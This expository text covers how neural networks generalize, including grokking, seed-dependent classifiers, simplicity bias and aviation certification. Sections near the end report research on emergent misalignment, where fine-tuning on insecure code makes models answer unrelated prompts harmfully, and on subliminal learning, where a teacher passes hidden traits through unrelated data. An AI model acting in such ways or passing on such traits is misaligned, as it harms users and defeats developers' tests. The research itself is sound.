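The trained weights could resemble this algorithm without the network relying on it, so Nanda and colleagues ran several tests. The five frequencies account for 95% of the variance in the network's scores across all 1.4 million combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variance in the unit's output.

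The most direct tests are ablations, which remove or replace part of a network's computation and measure how the loss changes. The algorithm needs only ten directions in the hidden layer's output, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 hidden units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
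| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than a uniform guess, which has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. Removing everything except those directions halves the full network's loss, so the network does not need a second method outside them.

The same ablations can track training. Barak and colleagues had used the term "progress measure" for a quantity that improves steadily while the error stays flat, as in their parity experiments. Nanda and colleagues defined two such measures for modular addition and used them to divide training into three phases. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed.

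- **Memorization (up to pass 1,400):** training loss falls, and removing the key frequencies makes little difference because the network doesn't use them yet.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400):** excluded loss rises, so the network relies more and more on the key frequencies even for its training pairs. Training and test loss stay flat.
- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000):** weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution, and test loss suddenly drops.

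The jump in test accuracy therefore comes at the end of a long, gradual change, but these measures can't forecast the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would happen.

The mechanism explains why this network generalizes, because the trigonometric identities hold for every pair, including the 70% left out of training. It does not explain why training led to rotations when other settings of the 227,000 weights also fit the training pairs, or why 3,830 pairs were enough.

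### Why the features are waves

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed that a much simpler network can learn the task. He trained a perceptron with one hidden layer, whose units square their summed inputs, using full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss without weight decay, and it still grokked.

He also wrote down weights that solve the task. Each hidden unit has a frequency and two phases, and computes

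$$\big(\cos(wa+\varphi_1)+\cos(wb+\varphi_2)\big)^2.$$

Expanding the square gives the wave cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + φ₁ + φ₂), which contains the sum, and several unwanted waves. The unit's output weight for answer *c* is cos(*wc* + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, so the phases cancel in the wanted wave, cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), but not in the others. If the phases are otherwise random, the wanted waves from different units add up and the unwanted ones mostly cancel. At the right answer, 400 wanted waves add up to 400, while 400 waves with random phases typically add up to about 14.

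Networks trained by gradient descent had weights close to single waves, with phases that nearly satisfied the same condition. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that this isn't enough evidence that the trained networks follow Gromov's formula.

Lazy training couldn't have produced this result. All (*p* − 1)² independent patterns that depend on both numbers jointly have the same eigenvalue, so by the sum-rule argument used earlier for parities, lazy training would need about 88% of the table to reach a learnability of 0.9. Gromov's perceptron generalized from 49% of the table, and he scaled its output in the way that lets features change in wide networks.

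Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain why training might produce waves. They define the margin as the smallest lead, across all pairs, of the right answer over the best wrong one when the overall size of the weights is fixed. For Gromov's kind of network with at least 4(*p* − 1) hidden units (448 when *p* is 113), they proved that in every maximum-margin solution, each hidden unit in use has a single frequency and every possible frequency appears in at least one unit. A restatement of the theorem in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) shows that the phases must also satisfy Gromov's condition.

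The proof compares the smallest lead with the average lead over all pairs and all wrong answers, which the smallest cannot exceed. The average is a sum of separate contributions from the hidden units, so each unit can be analyzed on its own. The units that contribute most for their size have one frequency each. Such units can be combined so that every lead is equal. The smallest lead then equals the highest possible average, so no other network can do better.

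The modulo 7 table shows why this requires every frequency. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores −0.5. If any frequency is missing, some wrong answers score closer to the right answer than others.

Earlier work had proved that as weight decay approaches zero, the weights with the lowest possible training objective approach the maximum margin. In Morwani and colleagues' experiments, trained networks approached it too. But their theorem assumes that the network trains on the whole table, so it can't establish how many examples are enough. It also measures the size of the weights by the cubes of the units' lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay uses squares. And it doesn't cover transformers, which matters because Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five frequencies instead of 56.

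### Why generalization comes late

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts how Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 as a competition between two solutions. Memorizing needs more weight for each additional example, while a general algorithm needs the same amount for any number of examples. Suppose memorizing adds 1 unit of squared weight per example and the algorithm needs 2,000 units in total. Weight decay then pushes the network toward memorizing below 2,000 examples and toward the algorithm above that. If the algorithm also takes longer to form, the network memorizes first and switches later.

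This account made two new predictions, which experiments confirmed. A network that has already generalized should stop generalizing if it continues training on too few examples, and a network trained near the threshold should generalize only partly. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) mentions other studies that also explain grokking by a "critical dataset size".

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, however. Nanda and colleagues' transformers grokked only with weight decay or some other regularizer, but Gromov's perceptron and the division network of Power and colleagues grokked without one.

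The size of the weights may matter more than the method used to reduce it. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) found that training loss is typically low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only when their size is in a middle range. A network that starts above this range can fit the training data immediately but generalizes only after its weights shrink. The paper used this idea to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking even in linear regression, so the delay has a more general cause than the rotation algorithm.

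In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) analyze gradient descent with weight decay for a broad class of networks. They divide test error into three parts, which come from limited data, imperfect fit to the training examples, and oscillations in the learned function. They describe grokking as training in which the network fits the examples well long before the oscillations die down. The network then generalizes if its weights fit the examples for long enough and some further conditions hold.

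This theory gives a sufficient condition for delayed generalization, but it doesn't give a prediction for modular addition. Its optimization part assumes smooth units and inputs drawn from a continuous distribution, whereas the inputs in modular addition are separate symbols. The theory also doesn't derive the waves or the number of pairs needed. Other work starts from the task. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) studies how training breaks a three-dimensional table of numbers into simple products, a problem chosen mainly for its connection to Gromov's kind of network.

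We still can't predict whether a network will generalize on a new table. No method could fill in the missing entries of a random table, but the table for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* follows a short formula, and Gromov reports that perceptrons fail on it too, even when trained on more than 90% of the entries. He says it isn't clear how to tell in advance which functions a given architecture will generalize on.

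### Similar networks, different algorithms

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that a small change to a network's architecture can change the algorithm it learns. They call the rotation method the clock and a second method the pizza. Transformers similar to Nanda and colleagues' often learned the pizza. The learned method switched sharply between the two as the networks' width and attention strength varied, and some networks learned more complicated solutions.

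The pizza method averages the points for *a* and *b*. Their midpoint lies along the line at angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2 from the center of the circle, and the hidden layer doubles this angle to get *w*(*a* + *b*). The resulting score is

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\;\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. It is small when the two points are almost opposite each other, and the scores then hardly distinguish between answers. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the factor for *k* = 1 is 0.22, so the right answer's lead at that frequency falls from 0.38 to 0.08. The other two frequencies make up for this, and with all three the right answer scores 1.75 and the best wrong one 0.22.

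Yip and colleagues found that this description was incomplete too. They studied a network modulo 59 that was thought to use the pizza method, but the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variance in its scores and the pizza formula for only 86%. The difference arose because most hidden units also had a weaker second wave, at twice each unit's main frequency. This wave adds to the right answer's score when the midpoint is near the center, where the pizza method fails. Researchers had missed this part of the mechanism despite studying modular addition closely for nearly two years.

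### From a mechanism to a proof

A correct account of a network's mechanism should help to prove how accurate the network is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on an even simpler task, in which transformers receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The transformers use a short mechanism, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copying whatever they attend to.

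Trying all 16.8 million inputs proves the network's exact accuracy without using any knowledge of how it works. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to show that if it is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix those simple inputs. Even shorter proofs use the rest of the mechanism to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The table gives averages over 151 trained networks.

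| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the rest of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guaranteed accuracy is another 25 points lower. The short proofs give much less precise results than an ordinary held-out test, but those results are certain.

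The short proofs guarantee less accuracy because of parts of the network that the mechanism doesn't explain. Suppose a score includes 100 small leftover terms, each +1 or −1. If their signs are unrelated, the total is usually about 10 in size, but a proof without information about the signs must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified the four matrices that determine attention. The simplification caused only a small error in the product of the matrices, but the worst case calculated from the separate errors was orders of magnitude larger, so the proof guaranteed nothing. In another proof, using a cruder limit on one leftover part lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%, although that part contributes almost nothing to the network's answers. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

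These transformers had no hidden layer of ReLUs, which is harder to analyze. Yip and colleagues took on that layer in the pizza networks and found that it approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\!\big(0,\cos(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi)\big)\,\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Each hidden unit contributes one rectangle under the curve. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, and its weights set the width. A network with 512 units and four main frequencies has roughly a hundred rectangles for each frequency. The curve's steepness limits how far the rectangles' total area can be from the area under the curve, so one can bound the error for all inputs without trying any of them.

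For the main part of this calculation, Yip and colleagues proved that the relative error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual errors were 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose because they don't account for how rectangles that are too large can offset neighbors that are too small. They also limit the hidden layer's error, not the share of wrong answers, so they don't prove that the network adds correctly.

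A loose bound can still show how complete an explanation is. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested an explanation of how networks learn to combine permutations of five objects. Across 100 networks, the proof based on this explanation guaranteed an accuracy near 100% for about half and guaranteed nothing (a lower bound of 0%) for the rest. For many of the networks with a 0% bound, the researchers found specific ways they departed from the explanation.

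### What interpretability of larger networks assumes

People already know an exact rule for each task these networks perform. For a language model, nobody knows which algorithms to look for, and there are far too many weights to study one by one. Researchers trying to understand the mechanisms of such models therefore rely on some common assumptions about features, all of which fit the modular-addition network fairly well.

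- **Features are linear:** each one corresponds to a direction, or a few directions, in a layer's output. The network's waves occupy ten directions.
- **Features are local:** each involves a limited part of the network. Most hidden units have one main frequency.
- **Features are sparse:** only a few of the many possible ones matter at a time. The network uses five of 56 frequencies.
- **Features are compositional:** later ones combine earlier ones. The network builds the angle for *a* + *b* from the angles for *a* and *b*.

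These assumptions may not hold in other networks. Yip and colleagues cite evidence that sparse linear features don't fully describe the most advanced language models. Researchers can use ablations to test a proposed mechanism in one network, but the results don't show whether the next network will have the same kind of features.

Simon and colleagues think a theory of training could give interpretability a firmer foundation. They consider assumptions about a network's weights useful for now, but think these should eventually be derived from a description of how training produces the weights. Morwani and colleagues' theorem does this on a small scale by deriving locality, meaning one frequency per unit, from the preference for wide margins. It doesn't derive sparsity, because the maximum-margin solution uses all the frequencies. Nobody has yet explained why the transformer uses only five.

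## Classifiers with equal test scores and different behavior

A network that adds with the clock method and one that adds with the pizza method can both fill in the whole table correctly, in which case they give the same answers. For most tasks, nobody can check every input, and networks with equal scores on a held-out test may follow rules that give different answers on inputs from another source. We can't tell from the score which rule a particular network follows.

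### One hundred copies of a language classifier

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of a classifier for this task. Every copy started from the same language model, Google's BERT, with a new output layer, and was trained on the same sentence pairs. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples, which both depend on the random seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator.

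On 9,815 held-out pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies agreed on average on 93.1% of the pairs, and all 100 got the same 526 pairs wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In the training data, a first sentence that contains all the words of the second usually implies the second, so a classifier can do well by checking only for shared words. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words although the first does not imply the second. HANS has only two possible answers, "implies" and "does not imply", so random guessing is right half the time.

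| Sentence pairs | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard held-out test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Words overlap, shortcut right | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Words overlap, shortcut wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passive turned into active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

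One copy got two thirds of the swapped sentences right and another got none, although their standard test scores were within about a point of each other. All the copies got almost every passive sentence wrong. So the seed determined how much a copy relied on the shortcut for some kinds of sentence, but every copy relied on it for others.

Some differences between copies are noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the same size of BERT 1,000 times on another sentence-pair task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimates that it would have been only 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. Noise of this size can't explain a range from 0% to 66%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) also describes evidence that the copies fall into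 two groups, one that uses syntax and one that uses the shortcut, and that the groups lie in separate basins of the loss.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out examples. This is a problem when those classifiers behave differently in use.

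They distinguish underspecification from a defect in the data. A network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks did help predict the labels, so the most accurate classifier on data from that source would have to use them, and retraining with a new seed would not fix the problem. With underspecification, a better classifier with the same score exists, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

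D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet with different random seeds. The copies' accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the copies scored between 17.3% and 22.1% on the pixelated photographs, even though they were practically tied on the standard test. Their standard scores didn't reliably predict which copies would do better on corrupted images.

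Pretraining on far more data did not consistently reduce the variation. Thirty copies of a larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images, varied less than the ResNet-50 copies on the pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but more on photographs with altered contrast (1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the ResNet-50 copies).

In their main medical example, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 networks, with five random seeds for each of three architectures, and all scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a standard measure that combines precision and recall. Kidney injury is about equally common at all times of day, but the timing of blood tests is informative because staff order routine tests in the morning and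 extra ones for patients they are worried about. A network could therefore learn a hospital's testing habits, which differ between hospitals, instead of its patients' physiology.

To test for this, the researchers shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks' scores fell and differed more from one another. The changes reversed many decisions in two networks that differed only in their random seeds, but the reversals in each were mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day scored just as well on the standard test, so scoring well on that test did not require depending on the time of day.

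A smaller test used ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, each trained with a different random seed. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital that bought a new type of camera might therefore get better or worse diagnoses depending on the seed.

### Repetitions on recent models

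The pattern has also appeared in models newer than BERT and ResNet-50. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, took a speech-recognition model containing a two-billion-parameter language model and fine-tuned six copies on 460 hours of recorded English, each with a different random seed. On held-out recordings from the same source, the copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, which has more varied speakers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy that had scored best on the original source did worst.

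All six copies started from identical weights, so the seed affected only the order of the examples and dropout. Most of the variation remained when dropout was disabled. With a model four times as large and three seeds, the differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Training on twice as much speech, with more variety, weakened the effect of the seed, but making three passes through the original data instead of one did not.

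The seed also changed the model's error rates for different groups of people. In one test set, Black speakers had the highest error rate, and it varied by 4.68 points between copies. The usual confidence interval, calculated from a single copy, was only 1.76 points wide because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for the seed.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that fine-tuned language models vary across seeds in their overall scores and their answers to individual examples. Two models that each get 60% of a test right might both be right on only 20% of it. The pretraining seed may matter even more, since D'Amour and colleagues found that BERT's pretraining seed affected which shortcuts the fine-tuned classifiers used. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides checkpoints for studying this, from pretraining runs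 that cover ten seeds and five model sizes. But the largest of these models has only 410 million weights, and repeating the experiment on a leading model would mean paying for many pretraining runs.

### How training picks among equal solutions

The seed can determine a classifier's behavior even in a perceptron with two inputs. Suppose the training data consist of (1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −1) with label −1, so the two features always agree. Without an offset, any weights with *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 0 classify both examples correctly. Each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights, so their difference never changes.

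The features disagree on the input (1, −1). The perceptron's score for this input is *w*₁ − *w*₂, which training did not change. A copy that started with weights (0.2, 0.1) outputs yes, and one that started with (0.1, 0.2) outputs no. Both copies classify every input from the training source correctly, and no amount of further data from that source would change either output.

If the first feature is three times as large, the training inputs are (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and each step adds three times as much to the first weight as to the second. After enough training, the weights are close to a multiple of (3, 1), so every copy gives (3, −1) a positive score, close to a multiple of 3 × 3 − 1 = 8. The implicit bias of gradient descent makes every copy follow the first feature, whatever the seed. If the label really depends on the second feature, every copy misclassifies (3, −1).

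The HANS results for swapped sentences resemble the first case, and those for passives resemble the second. But the perceptron's behavior can be calculated before training from the inputs and the starting weights. No theory does this for BERT, so McCoy and colleagues had to train the copies and test them on sentences that could reveal the shortcut to learn which ones used it. They suggest that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, and that a stronger built-in bias or a training set covering more kinds of sentence would reduce the variation.

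### When simplicity bias does harm

Simplicity bias is a leading explanation of why networks generalize, but it can also cause them to ignore useful information. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using images made of two parts. One class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other had a 1 above a truck. Either part was enough to tell the classes apart almost perfectly. A network called GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

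Four standard architectures trained on the combined images all reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Replacing the photographs with random ones did not change their predictions, while randomizing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. A network shown a 0 above a truck would therefore classify the image as a car with high confidence.

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. They prove that gradient descent can train a network with one hidden layer to classify almost perfectly while relying almost entirely on a feature that needs one piece and ignoring a feature that needs two. This holds even if the simpler feature leaves a much narrower gap between the classes.

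A network that relies on only the simplest feature is easy to fool. Suppose that 50 features each separate the classes by a similar distance. A classifier that combines all of them can have a margin about seven times (√50) as wide as one that uses a single feature, so it takes a much larger change to the input to reverse its answer. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the trained networks used only the simplest feature, and small changes to it were enough to make them misclassify inputs. This does not contradict the theorems that gradient descent widens margins, because for networks with hidden layers those theorems concern a margin computed from outputs, and they allow training to end at a solution that does not have the widest margin.

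Simplicity bias can even increase the ordinary test error. In another experiment, a classifier using only the simple feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any of the more complex features could reach 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 94% to 95% on the test. After the researchers removed the simple feature from the data, networks of the same size learned the complex features and scored 100%.

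These data sets were built to have features of very different complexity, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same bias explains failures on natural data. It would if misleading features, such as the background of a photograph, are usually simpler than the right ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) have since defined the bias more rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can also harm some groups of people even without an obvious shortcut. A network may do worse on a group whose examples are more complex for it, even when the data contain equal numbers from each group.

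### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on one task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on computer code with security flaws. The models then also gave harmful answers to some unrelated prompts, even ordinary ones such as "I am bored" (recounted in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A held-out test with more insecure code would have measured only whether the models had learned to write insecure code.

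*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned models could still refuse direct requests for harm while giving more misaligned answers to open-ended questions. This effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with forbidden requests.

Fine-tuning on insecure code often made the answers incoherent, so later researchers used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. These produced clearer cases in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Even a rank-one adapter was enough to produce the effect. Such an adapter multiplies a column of numbers by a row and adds the result to one of the model's tables of weights. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, it has 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

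Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also wanted to rule out that AI-written text carries hidden traits, so they used answers that people had written to chemistry questions on an online forum. They fine-tuned one model on the answers with the most votes and another on the answers with the fewest. Both models became broadly misaligned, and the one trained on the lowest-voted answers was worse. Bad content therefore increased the misalignment, but fine-tuning on good answers also caused some.

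Researchers have offered several explanations:

- **Personas:** the model learned from human writing to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to imitate unpleasant ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues consider this more a description of what changes than a mechanism.
- **Forgetting:** fine-tuning overwrites part of the earlier safety training, so behavior from pretraining returns. But Betley and colleagues reported in 2026 that the effect also seems to occur in models that have only been pretrained.
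- **Shared directions:** the fine-tuning examples push the model's internal representations in a direction that also produces harmful answers elsewhere.
- **An easier solution:** "behave badly in general" may be easier for training to reach than "behave badly only on this task". Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that the general solution was more efficient and more stable.

The last explanation is consistent with the account of implicit bias above. Both solutions fit the fine-tuning examples, and training tends to find the one that changes the model's other answers more. Soligo and colleagues found narrower solutions by adding a term to the loss that penalizes such changes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to find them by varying only how the step size changed during training, but no run gave much better behavior at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their runs, misalignment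 increased as the training loss fell.

They also tried to predict which questions would get harmful answers. Their statistical model used the network's internal responses to the questions before fine-tuning, and it explained 20% to 50% of the variation in the scores afterward. That is better than chance, but they had to fit the model to scores from networks they had already fine-tuned, so a developer can't use it to predict how a new set of examples will change a network.

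### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one network can pass a skill to another through data that seem unrelated to the skill. They demonstrated this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in both digit classifiers and language models. A theorem does explain much of this surprising result.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the digit experiment with 100 seeds.

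1. Create a multilayer perceptron with 13 outputs. Ten stand for the digits, and three have no meaning. Make a copy with the same random weights.
2. Train the original, called the teacher, to classify handwritten digits. The training ignores the three extra outputs, but they change anyway because they depend on the same hidden layers.
3. Train the copy, called the student, to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It receives no digits and no labels.
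4. Test the student on real digits, using its ten digit outputs.

The students got 55.28% of the digits right on average, and between 26% and 76% in individual runs. Guessing would give about 10%.

The reason is that both networks started from the same weights. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let *J* be the table of rates at which the extra outputs for one noise image change with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. For the squared loss, the student's first step of gradient descent is then

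$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

Because a square can't be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves toward the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects the extra outputs. This is true for any input. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step on the digits, it is in a direction that lowers the digit loss, so the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

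For example, suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights that start at (0, 0), and an extra output that rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second. If training moves the teacher to (3, −1), its extra output rises by 3 − 2 = 1. The student raises its own extra output by moving in the direction (1, 2), say to (0.1, 0.2). Its second weight moves away from the teacher's, but its overall distance from the teacher falls from 3.16 to 3.14. With many noise images, the errors in different directions tend to offset each other.

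The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that it does not guarantee that the student keeps following the teacher over a long training run, especially if the teacher has moved far from its starting weights. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared the student's gradient with the gradient for classifying digits throughout training. The two pointed partly in the same direction on 78% of steps. The cosine of the angle between them averaged only 0.0075, but this is still about four times the typical size for two random directions in a network with 270,000 weights.

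Removing the shared part of the gradient whenever it was positive reduced the student's accuracy on digits to 10.14%, although it matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the weak alignment caused the learning. A proposed defense, which keeps the student close to its starting behavior early in training, reduced accuracy only to 48.97%.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, connect the result to the neural tangent kernel, using a version that measures how training on an extra output changes a digit output through the shared hidden layers. This kernel predicts that more extra outputs transfer more of the skill, and that noise works better than ordinary images because it affects the hidden layers in more directions. They report experiments confirming both predictions.

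The theorem explains less about language models. In the main experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, researchers prompted a teacher model to act obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which fits the theorem. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that shared neither starting weights nor architecture. It also disputes that the effect depends on low-rank adapters, the small additions described above. Shared starting weights therefore seem sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

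*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a student language model learns to add a fixed direction to its internal representations. The nearest equivalent in the digit network is to train only the offsets, and the paper reports that accuracy then stayed near 10%. The two versions of the experiment may therefore have different mechanisms.

### How far testing can replace theory

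Engineers rely on many things they can't derive from theory. For example, they plan expensive training runs using scaling laws, and the plans usually work even though no theory reliably predicts the laws' exponents. When someone is deciding whether to use a classifier, whether it has passed the right tests may matter more than whether anyone can explain it.

D'Amour and colleagues largely take this view. They recommend "stress tests" designed for each application. These can compare results across groups of people, use data from a different source, or change one detail of an input and check whether the answer changes as it should. Removing a bad rule that a test exposes need not reduce accuracy, since underspecification means that other classifiers do equally well. The kidney network trained without the time of day is an example.

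Combining several copies of a network can also help. If the copies follow different rules, they will disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which can serve as a warning. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs and on 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. But when all the copies share a bias, they give the same wrong answer. Shah and colleagues found that combining independently trained networks made them somewhat more robust, but they still did not use any complex feature. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, had the same limitation. Bad copies can also outvote good ones. On the swapped sentences in HANS, the average copy was right only 19% of the time, so choosing the best copy would probably work better than a vote.

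Even a large set of stress tests leaves gaps. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with language, success on one test was usually a poor predictor of success on another, so each requirement needed its own test. Testing every combination of requirements can be impossible. If a medical classifier must work across 20 conditions, each either present or absent, there are more than a million combinations, and nobody can collect patients for all of them. The results also apply only to the copy that was tested, because retraining with the same code and data can produce a classifier that fails a test the earlier one passed.

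A developer who suspects that a model is fond of cats can test for that, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) identifies the main danger of subliminal learning as the trait that nobody specified or tested for. Removing every mention of a trait from the training data does not prevent it from spreading. A general theorem has an advantage over a test here because it covers traits that no one can name. It gives developers reason for concern about students that share their teacher's starting weights, whatever the data look like, but no assurance about other students.

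## Certifying a learned classifier for aircraft

Before aviation regulators approve software that could cause a crash, they want good test results and evidence of how engineers designed it. Engineers can't provide that design evidence in the usual form for a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has spent several years working out what evidence could replace it.

### Tracing requirements to code

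Developers of airborne software normally follow a standard called DO-178C. They break down what the software must do into detailed requirements and write code to meet each one. They must then trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement is a warning sign, because it may do something nobody asked for.

Suppose a requirement is to sound an alarm if the landing gear is up below 500 feet. The code checks two conditions, and a reviewer can see that it checks nothing else. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

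Now suppose the requirement is to find the runway in a camera image. A neural network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and sets negative sums to zero. A reviewer can trace this code easily, and a single test image may run every line. But the network's behavior depends on its weights, and with other weights the same code would recognize cats. Nobody can trace a particular weight to a requirement. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe the behavior of a system that learns from data.

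Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe a related mismatch in working methods. People who build networks train, test and revise repeatedly, while aviation standards expect fixed phases with documents for each. A few networks have still fitted the existing process, including one that classifies runway signs, but only up to assurance level C. (The levels run from E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety, to A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic.)

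### The W-shaped process

In July 2019, EASA began a ten-month project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control software. Their example was a landing system that uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images. The resulting report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), introduced a process that EASA calls learning assurance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a second project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that spots other aircraft.

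Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, so the diagram becomes a W.

1. Write the requirements for the network, including the conditions in which it has to work.
2. Collect and label examples that represent those conditions, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
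3. Choose the candidate architectures, the measures of performance and the strategy for selecting a network.
4. Train the candidates, compare them on the validation set and select one.
5. Measure that network's performance on the test set and study its failures.
6. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware.
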